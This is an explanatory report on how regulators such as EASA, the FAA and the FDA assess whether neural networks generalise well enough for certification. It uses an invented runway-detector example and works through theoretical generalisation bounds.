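# Verifying that neural networks generalise: evidence for certification

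## What generalisation means and why certification depends on it

Generalisation is a trained model's ability to give correct outputs for inputs that were not in its training data. It matters to regulators because training data are only a small sample of what a model will process in service. An aviation authority that approves a neural network for the cockpit has to judge from existing recordings how the network will behave in weather, light and places that nobody has recorded. Developers can support that judgement with mathematical bounds, tests on data kept out of training, analyses of how well their data cover the operating conditions, trials on fresh data, and formal proofs about the network. All of this evidence depends on a few definitions, and different communities use the same words for different things.

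A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers usually set the weights by supervised learning. They collect inputs, such as camera images, and label each one with the output they want. A learning algorithm passes the images through the network, measures how far each output is from its label, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After many repetitions the developers freeze the weights, and the network becomes a fixed function from images to outputs. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki et al., 2023) lists what then determines an output: the training code, the initial weights, the training data, the code that runs the finished network, and the current image. If the processing is deterministic, only the image changes in flight. This analysis would not apply to a network that kept learning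 in service, because its weights would change after the developers had tested it.

In the invented example used throughout, a developer wants approval for a detector that finds runways in images from a nose-mounted camera and draws a box around each one for the pilot. The developer has recorded 100,000 frames on 200 approaches to 20 runways, an average of ten approaches per runway and 500 frames per approach. The design resembles two real systems that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean studied in separate joint projects. The first was a visual landing guidance system, and the second, which EASA's *CoDANN II* describes, was a detector for other aircraft. Both combine a camera, conventional software that prepares the image, a neural network, and conventional software that joins detections from single frames into a continuous track.

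### The errors and the gap between them

Let f be the frozen network, x a frame and y its correct label. Let ℓ(f(x), y) be 1 if the network misses the runway, reports a runway where there is none, or draws the box too far off, and 0 otherwise. Let D be the probability distribution of frames in the intended operation, with every condition as common in D as it will be in service.

The **in-sample error** is the share of the m training frames that the detector gets wrong:

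E_in = (1/m) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over the training frames.

The **out-of-sample error** is the probability that it gets a new frame from D wrong:

E_out = the expected value of ℓ(f(x), y) when (x, y) comes from D.

Nobody can observe E_out, since that would take every frame the camera could ever deliver, each with a label. Developers estimate it with the **held-out error**, the share of wrong outputs on n frames that they kept out of training:

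E_test = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xⱼ), yⱼ), summed over the held-out frames.

The **generalisation gap** is then G = E_out − E_in, and its practical estimate is E_test − E_in.

The in-sample error is usually lower than E_out because the algorithm chose the weights for their low error on the training frames. The held-out frames were not used to choose the weights. If they are independent draws from D, the network errs on each with probability E_out, so the expected error rate over n of them is also E_out. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), and the condition is easy to break. Condurache's *A Safety View on Generalization for Machine Learning* lists as a safety concern test data that come from the right distribution but are not independent of the training data. In the runway example, two consecutive frames of one approach are nearly identical. If one is used for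 training and the other for testing, the test partly measures how well the network remembers its training data.

The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a research report for EASA, notes that definitions vary between documents. "Out-of-sample" is used especially inconsistently. Some writers use it for the unobservable expectation, others for the figure measured on a test set. EASA's March 2024 concept paper on machine learning counts training, validation and test data as "in sample" and reserves "out of sample" for data that the model first processes in operation, so even a test result is an in-sample figure. Condurache uses "generalization error" for the error over the whole distribution, while other authors use it for the gap. From here on, "out-of-sample error" means only the expectation E_out, and "held-out error" means the error measured on a test set.

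### New data and new conditions

"Out of sample" is also easy to confuse with "out of distribution". An out-of-sample frame is new but comes from the same conditions as the earlier data, while an out-of-distribution frame comes from different conditions. EASA warns in its glossary that data collected at another time, and possibly under other conditions or in another environment, are likely to be out of distribution. The 201st approach to one of the 20 runways, in the same season and with the same camera, gives out-of-sample frames. If all the recordings date from summer, an approach over snow gives out-of-distribution frames.

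Whether a 21st runway lies outside the distribution D depends on where the detector is meant to be used. If it is meant only for the 20 airfields where the developer recorded, the new runway is outside D. If it is meant for paved runways across Europe, and the 20 are a fair random sample of those, the new runway is just another draw from D. The frames are identical in both cases, so someone has to define the intended conditions before anyone can say which kind of novelty a frame represents. Until then, E_out has no definite value.

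The generalisation gap covers only new inputs from the training distribution. EASA's definition of generalisation capability restricts "unseen data" to such inputs, and the agency addresses out-of-distribution inputs separately, under robustness in adverse conditions. *CoDANN II* makes any performance guarantee on unseen data conditional on operational inputs matching the distribution identified during development. Even a very small gap measured on summer frames therefore gives no assurance about performance in snow.

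### A small gap is not a low error

Suppose the developer trains two detectors on the same frames and tests both on the same held-out set.

| | In-sample error | Held-out error | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5 percentage points |
| Model B | 6.0% | 6.2% | 0.2 percentage points |

B has the smaller gap between its error on old and new frames, so it generalises better by that measure, but it is the worse detector. Out of 10,000 new frames, A would get about 200 wrong and B about 620, which is an average of 10 and 31 errors over an approach of 500 frames. A detector that tossed a coin for every frame would have a gap of practically zero, because its error would be about 50% on both old and new frames.

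By definition, E_out = E_in + G, so a guarantee about G limits only how much worse the detector will do on new frames than on the training frames. To guarantee the error itself, the developer must add the in-sample error. The gap is still useful for diagnosis. A's gap suggests some overfitting: its weights have absorbed accidental features of the training frames along with the general look of a runway, so its training score overstates how well it will do on new frames. B is underfitting, because it has not learned the task even on the frames it trained on, and its poor training score accurately predicts poor performance in use.

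Condurache claims that failures of machine learning are mainly failures of generalisation. In his paper, generalisation means correct decisions on unseen data, so the claim is close to a truism, because every input in service is unseen. If the word refers to the generalisation gap instead, the claim is false, and B is the counterexample. An applicant who reports "good generalisation" should expect the regulator to ask which meaning they intend.

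Even A's 2.0% error is an average over frames, so a detector with that error could be wrong on most frames at dusk if dusk is rare in the test set. Gariel and colleagues recommend that developers set separate limits on missed detections and false alarms, and further limits for particular situations such as poor weather or a nearby target.

### Operating conditions and approval

Aviation has terms for the conditions that D should represent. The **operational domain** is the set of conditions in which the whole system is meant to work. The **operational design domain** (ODD) applies to the machine-learning component inside the system and is more detailed, giving the range of each relevant parameter within which the component should function. For the aircraft detector in *CoDANN II*, the operating conditions include daytime flight in good visibility, from one hour after sunrise to one hour before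 sunset, at least 300 feet above the ground, with the aircraft banked by no more than 60 degrees to either side. An ODD for the runway detector would need similar entries, plus others for distance to the runway, surface type, markings and the state of the lens.

EASA's definition includes the parameters' ranges, their distribution within those ranges, and the dependencies between them, as when the possible heights of the sun depend on latitude and season. With the distribution and dependencies included, an ODD comes close to a written description of D, but producing one is hard. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, starts from the complaint that EASA makes these domains central but gives developers no further guidance on how to define them. The list of parameters can also be too short. EASA uses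 the word "novelty" for data that lie inside every stated range but would have fallen outside if the developer had thought of one more parameter. For example, glare from a wet runway is a novelty if nobody listed surface water as a parameter.

In **certification**, an authority establishes that a product meets the requirements for its intended use, and approves it. The requirements generally state what the applicant must achieve, and a **means of compliance** is a method the authority accepts for showing that the applicant has achieved it. For aircraft software the standard example is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C, which an international committee wrote and both EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration accept. An **assurance argument** is a structured chain of claims and evidence leading to the conclusion that a system is safe enough for its use. In the runway example, one link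 would run from the held-out error to the out-of-sample error. It would hold only if another claim in the chain were true, that the test frames resemble real approaches.

### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

Conventional software also meets inputs in service that nobody tested, but its certification does not depend on generalisation because reviewers can read the rules that cover those inputs. Engineers write down what the software must do and then write code that does it. Under DO-178, as Gariel and colleagues explain, they must trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code. Take a requirement to suppress an output below 300 feet. A reviewer can find the line that compares the height with 300, and can then infer the software's behaviour at every other height from a few tests on either side of the threshold, because 299 feet and 150 feet follow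 the same branch.

A network contains no such rule to read. Engineers use one because nobody can write down in terms of pixels what a runway looks like in every light. No line of code or identifiable group of weights corresponds to the requirement "detect the runway in haze". The code that runs the network is short and engineers can trace it, but the same code with different weights would detect ships. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics supplier, describe problems with both the requirements and the implementation. The intended behaviour emerges from training instead of from written "shall" statements, and the weights that produce it mean nothing to a human reader.

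Structural coverage, which measures how much of a program's code the tests have executed, fails as well. In conventional software, if no test covers heights below 300 feet, the branch for low heights stays unexecuted, coverage falls short of 100%, and an engineer looks for the missing test or the superfluous code. A typical image network has no such branches. It performs the same multiplications and additions on every frame, using all its weights. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can yield 100% coverage. One clear frame at noon would give the runway detector full coverage without showing how it behaves at dusk. Researchers have adapted software-testing methods to networks, for instance by generating synthetic images in search of unexpected outputs. These methods find real faults and show where more training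 data would help, but they do not restore the link to a written rule.

Some traditional verification still applies. Gariel and colleagues use it for requirements on speed, determinism and execution errors, and EASA keeps the requirements-based approach for the system as a whole. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), written to assess whether existing aerospace standards suit machine learning, found that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), also from the German Aerospace Center, goes further, judging the requirement-driven framework unsuitable for systems that developers build from data. The milder verdict fits the facts better, since much of the old process still applies around the network, although reviewers lose the part that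 told them how the function behaves on untested inputs.

Testing alone cannot fill that gap either. The network in *CoDANN II* takes colour tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, and with eight bits per colour the number of possible tiles has about 1.9 million digits. Physics also helps less than it does with older sensors. Gariel and colleagues contrast the camera with radar, where engineers can model each step from the emitted pulse to the detection and build the case from known parts. With a camera and a network, engineers have to work from the top down, training the whole network, measuring it on a sample, and arguing statistically from the sample to the rest. Gariel and colleagues say the goal is to show that acceptable performance on the certification data set implies performance in the operational domain.

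Certifying a neural network relies on a claim that it generalises, whereas certifying ordinary code relies on tracing it line by line. EASA calls the work of supporting this claim **learning assurance**, meaning the planned activities that give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model generalises and is robust enough for its task. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

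## What aviation and other regulators ask for

EASA gives its fullest account of learning assurance in its concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue dates from March 2024. The paper is guidance rather than law, and is meant to show applicants what later rules will probably require. In the meantime, EASA can apply it to an individual project through a project-specific document. The paper consists of numbered objectives, most of them one sentence long and many followed by an "anticipated means of compliance". It covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that act alongside a person who can override them (Level 2). The runway detector is Level 1 because the pilot makes every decision.

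### The W-shaped process

Aerospace engineers usually draw development as a V. Down the left side, they break the requirements for an aircraft into requirements for systems, components and finally code, and up the right side they test the code, the components and the whole aircraft. EASA keeps the V for conventional parts. It adds a second V, making a W, for the network and the software directly around it, which it calls the AI/ML constituent. The first V ends with a trained and tested model on the developer's computers, and the second ends with the same model running on the aircraft's hardware.

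The applicant starts with requirements for the constituent, including the ODD parameters (Objective DA-03) and data quality (DA-04). Data quality covers completeness, representativeness and the independence of the data sets from one another. For the runway detector, a performance requirement might be that it is wrong on no more than 2% of frames within three nautical miles of the runway, and a data requirement might be that all frames from one approach stay in the same data set. Specialists then review the ODD parameters, their ranges and their dependencies.

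In the next step, data management, the applicant collects and labels recordings and divides them into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate models, and a test set (DM-06). For safety-related applications, EASA wants a test set that shares no data point with the other two. The test set should preferably consist of real recordings, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at the edge of the flight envelope. Taken literally, the ban on shared data points is too weak for video, because a developer could train on one frame of an approach and test on the next. The applicant needs the stricter rule that keeps all frames from an approach in the same set.

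Before training, the applicant describes the model's architecture, chooses the learning algorithm and states the performance it expects on each of the three sets (LM-02). At this point EASA also asks for a generalisation bound (LM-04). The applicant then trains the model, records how the error changes during training, and compares models of different complexity on the validation set. EASA wants the applicant to balance underfitting against overfitting and to show that the training is reproducible (LM-07).

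Developers use the held-out test set in the step that EASA calls learning process verification. They measure the trained model's performance on it (LM-09) and compare the result with the generalisation bound (LM-14). They also check that small disturbances such as sensor noise do not disrupt the output (LM-12), and test the model in adverse conditions such as snow and fog (LM-13). If the results are poor, the developer may change the data or the model. EASA warns that this can invalidate the test set and force the applicant to assemble a new one. Once developers have changed a design because of a test result, the same test is no longer an independent check on the new design.

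In the second V, engineers convert the frozen model to run on the aircraft's processor, sometimes with lower-precision arithmetic. They have to show that the conversion has not degraded the model (IMP-06) and measure its performance on the test set again (IMP-08). If the error rises from 2.0% on the developer's computers to 2.3% on the flight computer, the applicant must explain the difference. *CoDANN II*, by EASA and Daedalean, treats as a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold on the flight computer.

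Finally, the applicant reviews the verification itself. The test data must cover the whole ODD (DM-08), and the performance evaluation must cover all pairs of ODD parameters (LM-16). Suppose the runway detector's ODD has ten parameters, each divided into four bands. There are 45 pairs of parameters with 16 combinations each, so the applicant must cover 720 combinations. Covering all ten parameters together would require more than a million. The pairwise rule is more practical, but a test set that meets it could include dusk with rain, dusk with worn markings, and rain with worn markings, and never all three together.

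### The objectives on generalisation bounds

Objective LM-04 reads: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." Objective LM-14 reads: "The applicant should verify the anticipated generalisation bounds using the test data set." EASA uses the absolute value of the gap G and gives a bound the form

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is the largest gap the applicant will tolerate and δ is the accepted probability that the promise fails. Take ε as 2 percentage points and δ as 1%. Model A from the earlier example, with its in-sample error of 0.5%, would then have an out-of-sample error below 2.5% with 99% confidence. The 99% refers to the collection of the data. If the developer repeated the recording and training many times, the gap would reach 2 points in fewer than 1% of the repetitions. It does not mean that the detector works on 99% of flights.

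EASA sets no values for ε and δ, so an applicant could satisfy the wording by promising a gap of at most 100 percentage points, which every model achieves. EASA considers the bounds from classical learning theory to be often too large for neural networks, and suggests that applicants can meanwhile calculate a bound from a large test set.

That suggestion is hard to reconcile with LM-14. If the applicant calculated the bound from the test set, checking it against the same test set cannot fail. A real check would need a separate test set, which EASA does not ask for. Even when the bound comes from theory, the check adds little to what the held-out error already shows. A held-out error of 4% on a large test set would show that a bound of 2.5% was probably wrong. An error of 2.0% would be consistent with the bound, but the regulator would have learned almost as much from the 2.0% alone.

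Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from LM-09 and IMP-08, the two plain measurements on the test set. Objective LM-08, on the bias and variance of the chosen model, helps little because EASA has the applicant calculate both from the in-sample error, which does not depend on new data.

The measured performance then goes into the safety assessment, where EASA departs from conventional aviation practice. Analysts conventionally assign failure probabilities to hardware but not to software, and rely on a disciplined development process to keep software errors rare. For a neural network, EASA wants an empirical probability for each failure mode that matters to safety. The runway developer would have to supply separate rates for missed runways, false runways and misplaced boxes, which the analysts would use to calculate risk.

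### Criticality limits and the coming rules

EASA compensates for the weakness of this evidence by restricting where applicants may use machine learning. Aviation authorities grade components by the harm that a failure could cause, from level A, where the aircraft could be lost, to level E, where safety is unaffected. For models trained on labelled data, EASA will at first accept nothing above level C. Air traffic management software has its own scale, from 1 (the strictest) to 4, and there EASA will accept nothing above level 3. EASA's table of equivalents matches software level 2 with level C, so the limit is slightly lower for air traffic management than for aircraft. EASA also does not let designers lower the assurance level of one part of the AI/ML constituent by pointing to another part that backs it up.

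EASA sets the ceiling at level D for models that learn from unlabelled data, partly because generalisation bounds are hard to provide for them. Good test scores do not raise these ceilings. If the safety assessment put the runway detector at level B, the developer would have to redesign the system so that a wrong box did less harm, for example by giving the pilot an independent source of guidance.

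EASA is now turning the concept paper into rules. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 02 as the basis and divide the work into four successive parts: a general framework, general means of compliance and guidance, adaptations for the aviation domains listed in the EU AI Act, and adaptations for other domains, such as aerodromes. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation, with a second stage to follow. According to EASA, the NPA contains detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

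In *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale trade-press article, EASA described the NPA in less technical terms than the concept paper uses. Organisations would have to define each system's operational domain and show that their training, validation and test data accurately represent it. They would also have to keep the data sets independent, verify performance and robustness, and watch for deviations in service using measurable indicators. As in the concept paper, EASA would at first limit the criticality of AI systems. It would not allow a certified system to keep learning in operation.

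The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that it wants AI certified to the same standards as any other system. It considers "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or track, unsuitable for safety-critical use. Strictly applied, that position would exclude the runway detector and most other image networks. EASA's approach assumes that evidence about data and performance can partly make up for not understanding the system. The pilots' objection is strongest for conditions that the test data barely cover, because there the regulator lacks both understanding and measurements.

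The second proposal will connect the general framework to the existing regulations for aircraft, operations, licensing and air traffic management. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned it for 2026. In September 2026, EASA (2026) summarised its AI work for the civil aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific. The summary lists NPA 2025-07 and a new draft of the concept paper but no second proposal, which suggests EASA had not published it by then. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a slide deck by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, places this phase of the work in 2024–2027.

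EASA opened its new draft, Proposed Issue 03, to comment for ten weeks. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI, and systems that operate without a person present. It may also soften the ban on lowering assurance levels. An unofficial reading, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes a one-level reduction for systems that demonstrably make operations safer overall, except where a failure could be catastrophic. If EASA keeps that provision, an applicant with a convincing safety benefit could face lighter evidence requirements, possibly including those for generalisation.

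### The joint industry standard

Aviation authorities usually leave the details of compliance to industry standards, as they did with DO-178C for software. For machine learning, a joint committee of EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States is writing a standard, ED-324/ARP6983. Cofer (2023) outlined an early version in which developers define the operational design domain (ODD) and train the model on data that represent it. They then verify the trained model for generalisation, stability and robustness, and implement it by traditional methods. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the committee has since adopted EASA's W-shaped process and its idea of learning assurance.

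The standard is late. The committee opened a draft to consultation in August 2025 and aimed to publish in June 2026, then moved the target to 31 December 2026. As of October 2026, applicants are still working from drafts. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee, in which regulators take part, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. The delay matters most to EASA, which told the industry that it needs the standard in time for its rulemaking. Without the standard, applicants have to negotiate the details of compliance for each project.

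According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a more basic objection that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model installed in the aircraft.

### The FAA's emphasis on the finished model

The FAA began later than EASA and works from individual applications. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, it commits to using existing certification processes wherever they still work and to starting with low-risk functions. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, whose weights are fixed, from "learning" AI, which changes in service, and intends to approve only learned AI at first. When an application raises a new question, the FAA settles it with the applicant in an issue paper, which records the agreed means of compliance for that project.

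The first worked example comes from Collins Aerospace, which employs one of Bezzecchi's co-authors. Collins proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, and the project was assigned the second-lowest level, D. The company gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, an account of how it had collected the data and trained the model, and test results against the requirements. The FAA accepted a means of compliance on that basis. The network was only one part of a larger system, but the FAA did not relax its demands for that reason.

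The Collins network is easier to test than the runway detector because it replaces an existing algorithm that takes a lot of computing power. The developers can run the old algorithm on any input to get the right answer, so they can produce as many new labelled test cases as their computers allow. For the same reason, EASA lets applicants whose networks imitate an accurate model build the whole test set from that model's outputs. Nobody has an algorithm that gives the correct box for every possible view of a runway, so the runway detector's developer has to record images in flight and label them.

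In meetings with industry, the FAA listed six characteristics of a trained model from which applicants should derive requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues report them as follows:

- **Precision:** how closely the model's output agrees with the expected output in the modelling data.
- **Behaviour:** what the model does inside its ODD, which is intended, and outside it, which is not.
- **Expected error:** a statistical measurement of the error when the model makes predictions.
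- **Level of confidence:** a quantitative statistical assessment of how good the output is.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.
- **Data completeness:** coverage of all valid inputs by the modelling data.

An applicant could calculate a generalisation gap from the list, although the list does not mention one. If the modelling data are the training data, precision corresponds to the in-sample error and the expected error to the out-of-sample error. The FAA asks for the out-of-sample error directly, which is an advantage because a poor detector can satisfy a bound on the gap alone, as the comparison of Models A and B showed. The FAA leaves the thresholds to each project, so it is no stricter than EASA about how low the error must be.

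Trung Pham of the FAA took the argument further in 2025, holding that the way engineers verify a requirement should not depend on how they developed the item. On this view, if a system must miss no more than one runway in a thousand, the authority should check that requirement in the same way whether the developers trained a network or wrote the rules by hand.

Good arguments support this position. A developer can complete every step of the W-shaped process and still deliver Model B, and the authority cannot determine from records of those steps how often the detector misses a runway. Training methods also change quickly, so a rule tied to one method may be out of date before it takes effect. An error rate measured on the installed model remains meaningful whatever the training method.

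The case for EASA's position is that a test result counts as evidence only under conditions that a regulator cannot check by examining the finished network. A held-out error of 2.0%, for example, estimates the out-of-sample error only if the test frames represent real approaches, are independent of the training frames, and played no part in choosing the model. Suppose a developer tries fifty networks on the test set and submits the one with the best score. That score is probably partly luck, so it overstates how well the network will do in service. Another developer might submit exactly the same network, with the same score, after testing it once. The regulator would need the development records to know that the second developer's score deserves more trust.

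Each authority is right about a different part of the process. The statistical argument from a test set to the out-of-sample error does not depend on the learning algorithm, the starting weights or the number of training runs, provided the test data are sound and stay out of the design, so the FAA can reasonably rely on the test result for those matters. But the argument depends entirely on how developers gathered, divided and used the data, and EASA's demand for process evidence is hard to avoid there. The FAA seems to accept this in practice, since it received an account of data collection from Collins and lists data completeness among its characteristics. EASA also requires tests of both the trained and the installed model.

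Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that, because of the remaining differences, an applicant who wants approval in both the United States and the European Union may have to pay for the certification work twice. They recommend joint pilot projects and mutual acceptance of findings under the existing safety agreement between the two. They work for manufacturers and a supplier, so they have an interest in a single process, but duplicated evidence would also take up regulators' time without making the network any safer.

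### Medicine, road vehicles and the EU AI Act

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies mainly on test results when it reviews medical devices that use machine learning. In 2021, it published ten principles of good machine learning practice with the Canadian and British regulators. The principles include using representative patient data, testing under clinically relevant conditions, and keeping training and test data independent. The medical regulators are more specific than EASA about independence, and expect developers to consider every likely source of dependence, including the patient, the hospital and how the data were acquired. Two scans of one patient raise the same problem as two frames of one landing approach, and a developer following the medical principle would have to deal with it. The principles are recommendations, and none of them calls for a mathematical bound.

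Carmakers work with voluntary standards from the International Organization for Standardization. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without any part failing, such as a camera system not recognising a pedestrian in an unusual costume. Developers classify driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They test the known hazardous scenarios and must then argue that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low, often with a target for the distance or time driven. Handling unknown scenarios is a generalisation problem, which the standard addresses through testing and analysis. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds AI-specific guidance, including requirements for data sets. Under it, developers also assemble their evidence in an assurance argument.

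The EU AI Act applies across sectors and is much less specific. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. The Act gives no figure for an appropriate level and no method for showing that a system has reached it. Other articles set process requirements, including for risk management and the quality of training, validation and test data. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025), which proposes a framework for verifying compliance, finds a persistent gap between the Act's requirements and the methods for showing that a system meets them.

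The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). For aircraft equipment, the Act requires the EU to take Article 15 into account when writing aviation rules, rather than imposing it directly. This is why EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to the Act.

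| | Bound | Test result | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Yes, on the generalisation gap | Yes, for the trained and the installed model | Yes, for the whole W-shaped process |
| FAA | Not by name, but expected error and a level of confidence | Yes, for the installed model | Partly, agreed for each project |
| FDA principles | No | Yes, on representative patients | Yes, as recommended practice |
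| ISO 21448 | No | Yes, often against distance or time targets | Yes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | Yes, as part of an assurance argument | Yes |
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, as declared accuracy | Yes, in other articles |

Only EASA explicitly asks for a bound on the generalisation gap. A developer who has satisfied the FAA with a measured error and a confidence level would still have to address EASA's LM-04 and find a bound small enough to be worth submitting.

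## Theoretical bounds on the generalisation gap

The generalisation bounds that EASA asks for in Objective LM-04 can come from theorems of learning theory. The developer puts in the number of training examples n, a measure of the model's complexity, and the accepted probability of failure δ. Most bounds have roughly the form that the MLEAP Consortium gives, with G for the gap:

G ≤ √( (complexity + ln(1/δ)) / n ), with probability at least 1 − δ.

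The bound shrinks with more data and grows with a more flexible model, because such a model can overfit more easily. Families of bounds differ mainly in how they measure model complexity. An applicant needs a bound of at most a few percentage points.

Nearly all of these bounds assume that the training examples and the future inputs are drawn independently from one distribution D. Neighbouring frames in the runway recordings are nearly identical, so they are not independent. If the developer counts approaches instead of frames, n falls from 100,000 to 200, and a bound proportional to 1/√n becomes about 22 times larger. The calculations below treat all 100,000 frames as independent, which favours the bounds.

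A change in conditions has a larger effect. If 5% of the frames in service showed snow and no training frame did, Model A could fail on all the snow frames and 2.5% of the rest. Its total error would be about 7.4%, which would not contradict a bound of 2.5%.

### Counting the possible networks

For a single network fixed before any data is collected, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the network's error on n examples understates its true error by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For 100,000 frames and δ = 1%, this is about 0.5 percentage points.

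Training spoils this argument, because the algorithm picks the weights that did well on those very frames. If thousands of people each toss a coin ten times, somebody will probably get ten heads, and choosing that person afterwards proves nothing about the coin. The theorem therefore has to hold for every network that the algorithm could have picked. With M possible networks, it is enough to allow each one a failure probability of δ/M, which gives

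E_out ≤ E_in + √( ln(M/δ) / 2n ).

Researchers call such results PAC bounds, for "probably approximately correct". Walker and Lomuscio (2024) start from this inequality in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* and point out that it is useless for a neural network if M counts every possible setting of the weights. A network with a million eight-bit weights has 2^8,000,000 settings, which would make the added term for the runway data about 527 percentage points.

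Vapnik and Chervonenkis found a better way to count. Two settings of the weights that label every frame identically can count as one, so only the number of different labellings matters. The theory is simplest for yes/no decisions, so let the detector merely report whether a frame contains a runway. The growth function m(k) is the largest number of different ways in which networks of a given architecture can label k frames. The **VC dimension** is the largest k for which they can produce all 2^k labellings. A straight line in a plane, for example, can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but it cannot separate any four points in all sixteen, so its VC dimension is 3. The bound is

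E_out ≤ E_in + √( (8/n) ln(4 m(2n)/δ) ).

It contains 2n because the proof compares the training set with an imaginary second set of the same size. For an architecture with a VC dimension of 1,000,000 and the 100,000 runway frames, 2n is 200,000. This is well below the VC dimension, so the networks can produce every labelling, and m(2n) = 2^200,000. With δ = 1%, the logarithm is about 138,635. Multiplying by 8/100,000 gives 11.1, and the square root is 3.33. The theorem therefore guarantees that the out-of-sample error exceeds the in-sample error by no more than 333 percentage points, which is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%.

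More recordings would eventually help, because m(2n) grows far more slowly than 2^(2n) once n is well above the VC dimension. But with a VC dimension of a million, the developer would need about 285 billion independent frames to bring the added term down to 2 percentage points. A million is a modest value, because the VC dimension of ordinary networks grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the number of layers.

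The VC bound also seems to change in the wrong direction as networks grow. It gets looser, whereas MLEAP cites experiments on handwritten digits in which wider networks made fewer test errors. In some experiments, test error falls, rises, then falls again as network size increases, a pattern known as double descent. Lee and Cherkassky, whose 2022 analysis MLEAP also reports, argue that VC theory can explain this pattern if applied properly. Even if they are right, the theory does not give a usable bound for a large image network.

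### Networks that can learn random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, showed that a less crude way of counting would not solve the problem. They took CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. Ordinary image networks still reached zero training error. They classified about one in ten test images correctly, no better than guessing, so the gap was about 90 percentage points. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. When trained on the true labels, the same architectures classified most test images correctly.

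This result shows that a bound cannot be useful if it depends only on the architecture, the images and the number of examples. Such a bound has the same value whether the network is trained on real or random labels. It must be at least about 90 percentage points to hold for the network trained on random labels, so it cannot be small for the one trained on real labels.

**Rademacher complexity** is a measure of exactly this ability to fit noise. For each training frame, toss a coin to get σᵢ = +1 or −1. Then find the network whose outputs, also +1 or −1, agree best with the tosses, and average the agreement over many rounds:

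R = average over σ of max over f of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ).

The corresponding bound is

E_out ≤ E_in + R + 3√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

For the runway data, the last term is only about 1.5 points. But if the architecture can match every sequence of coin tosses, R is 1 and the bound adds more than 100 points. Rademacher complexity improves on the VC dimension because it takes the actual images into account, and it gives good bounds for simple models on well-behaved data. It gives no useful bound for large networks because they can memorise the whole training set.

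Other researchers study the learning algorithm instead. An algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing any one training example barely changes the resulting model. Stable algorithms have small gaps, but uniform stability depends only on the algorithm, not on whether the labels are true or random, so the same random-label experiment is evidence against this approach too.

### Weight sizes and margins

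A network that has learned a simple pattern may need smaller weights than one that has memorised noise, even if the architecture is the same. Norm-based measures use this idea. One of the formulas in MLEAP's review is

C = (1/γ²) ∏ 4‖Wᵢ‖²,

where the product runs over the layers. ‖Wᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in layer i. The margin γ is the smallest lead, over all training examples, of the correct answer's score over the best wrong one. A network with small weights and clear decisions has a low C, and the bound on the gap is of the order of √(C/n).

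The product over layers makes C very large. For a network with 20 layers, a norm of 2 in each and a margin of 1, C is 16^20, or about 10^24. With 100,000 frames, √(C/n) is about 3.5 billion. The formula assumes that every layer amplifies a disturbance by the maximum possible amount at the same time, which trained networks do not do on real images.

Such measures could still be useful for comparing networks. MLEAP describes 2017 work by Neyshabur and colleagues that found lower values for networks trained on true labels than for those trained on random ones, as one would hope. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) ran a much harder test, training more than 10,000 convolutional networks, the usual type for images. They systematically varied settings such as depth, width, batch size and learning rate, and checked how well more than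 40 complexity measures tracked the generalisation gap.

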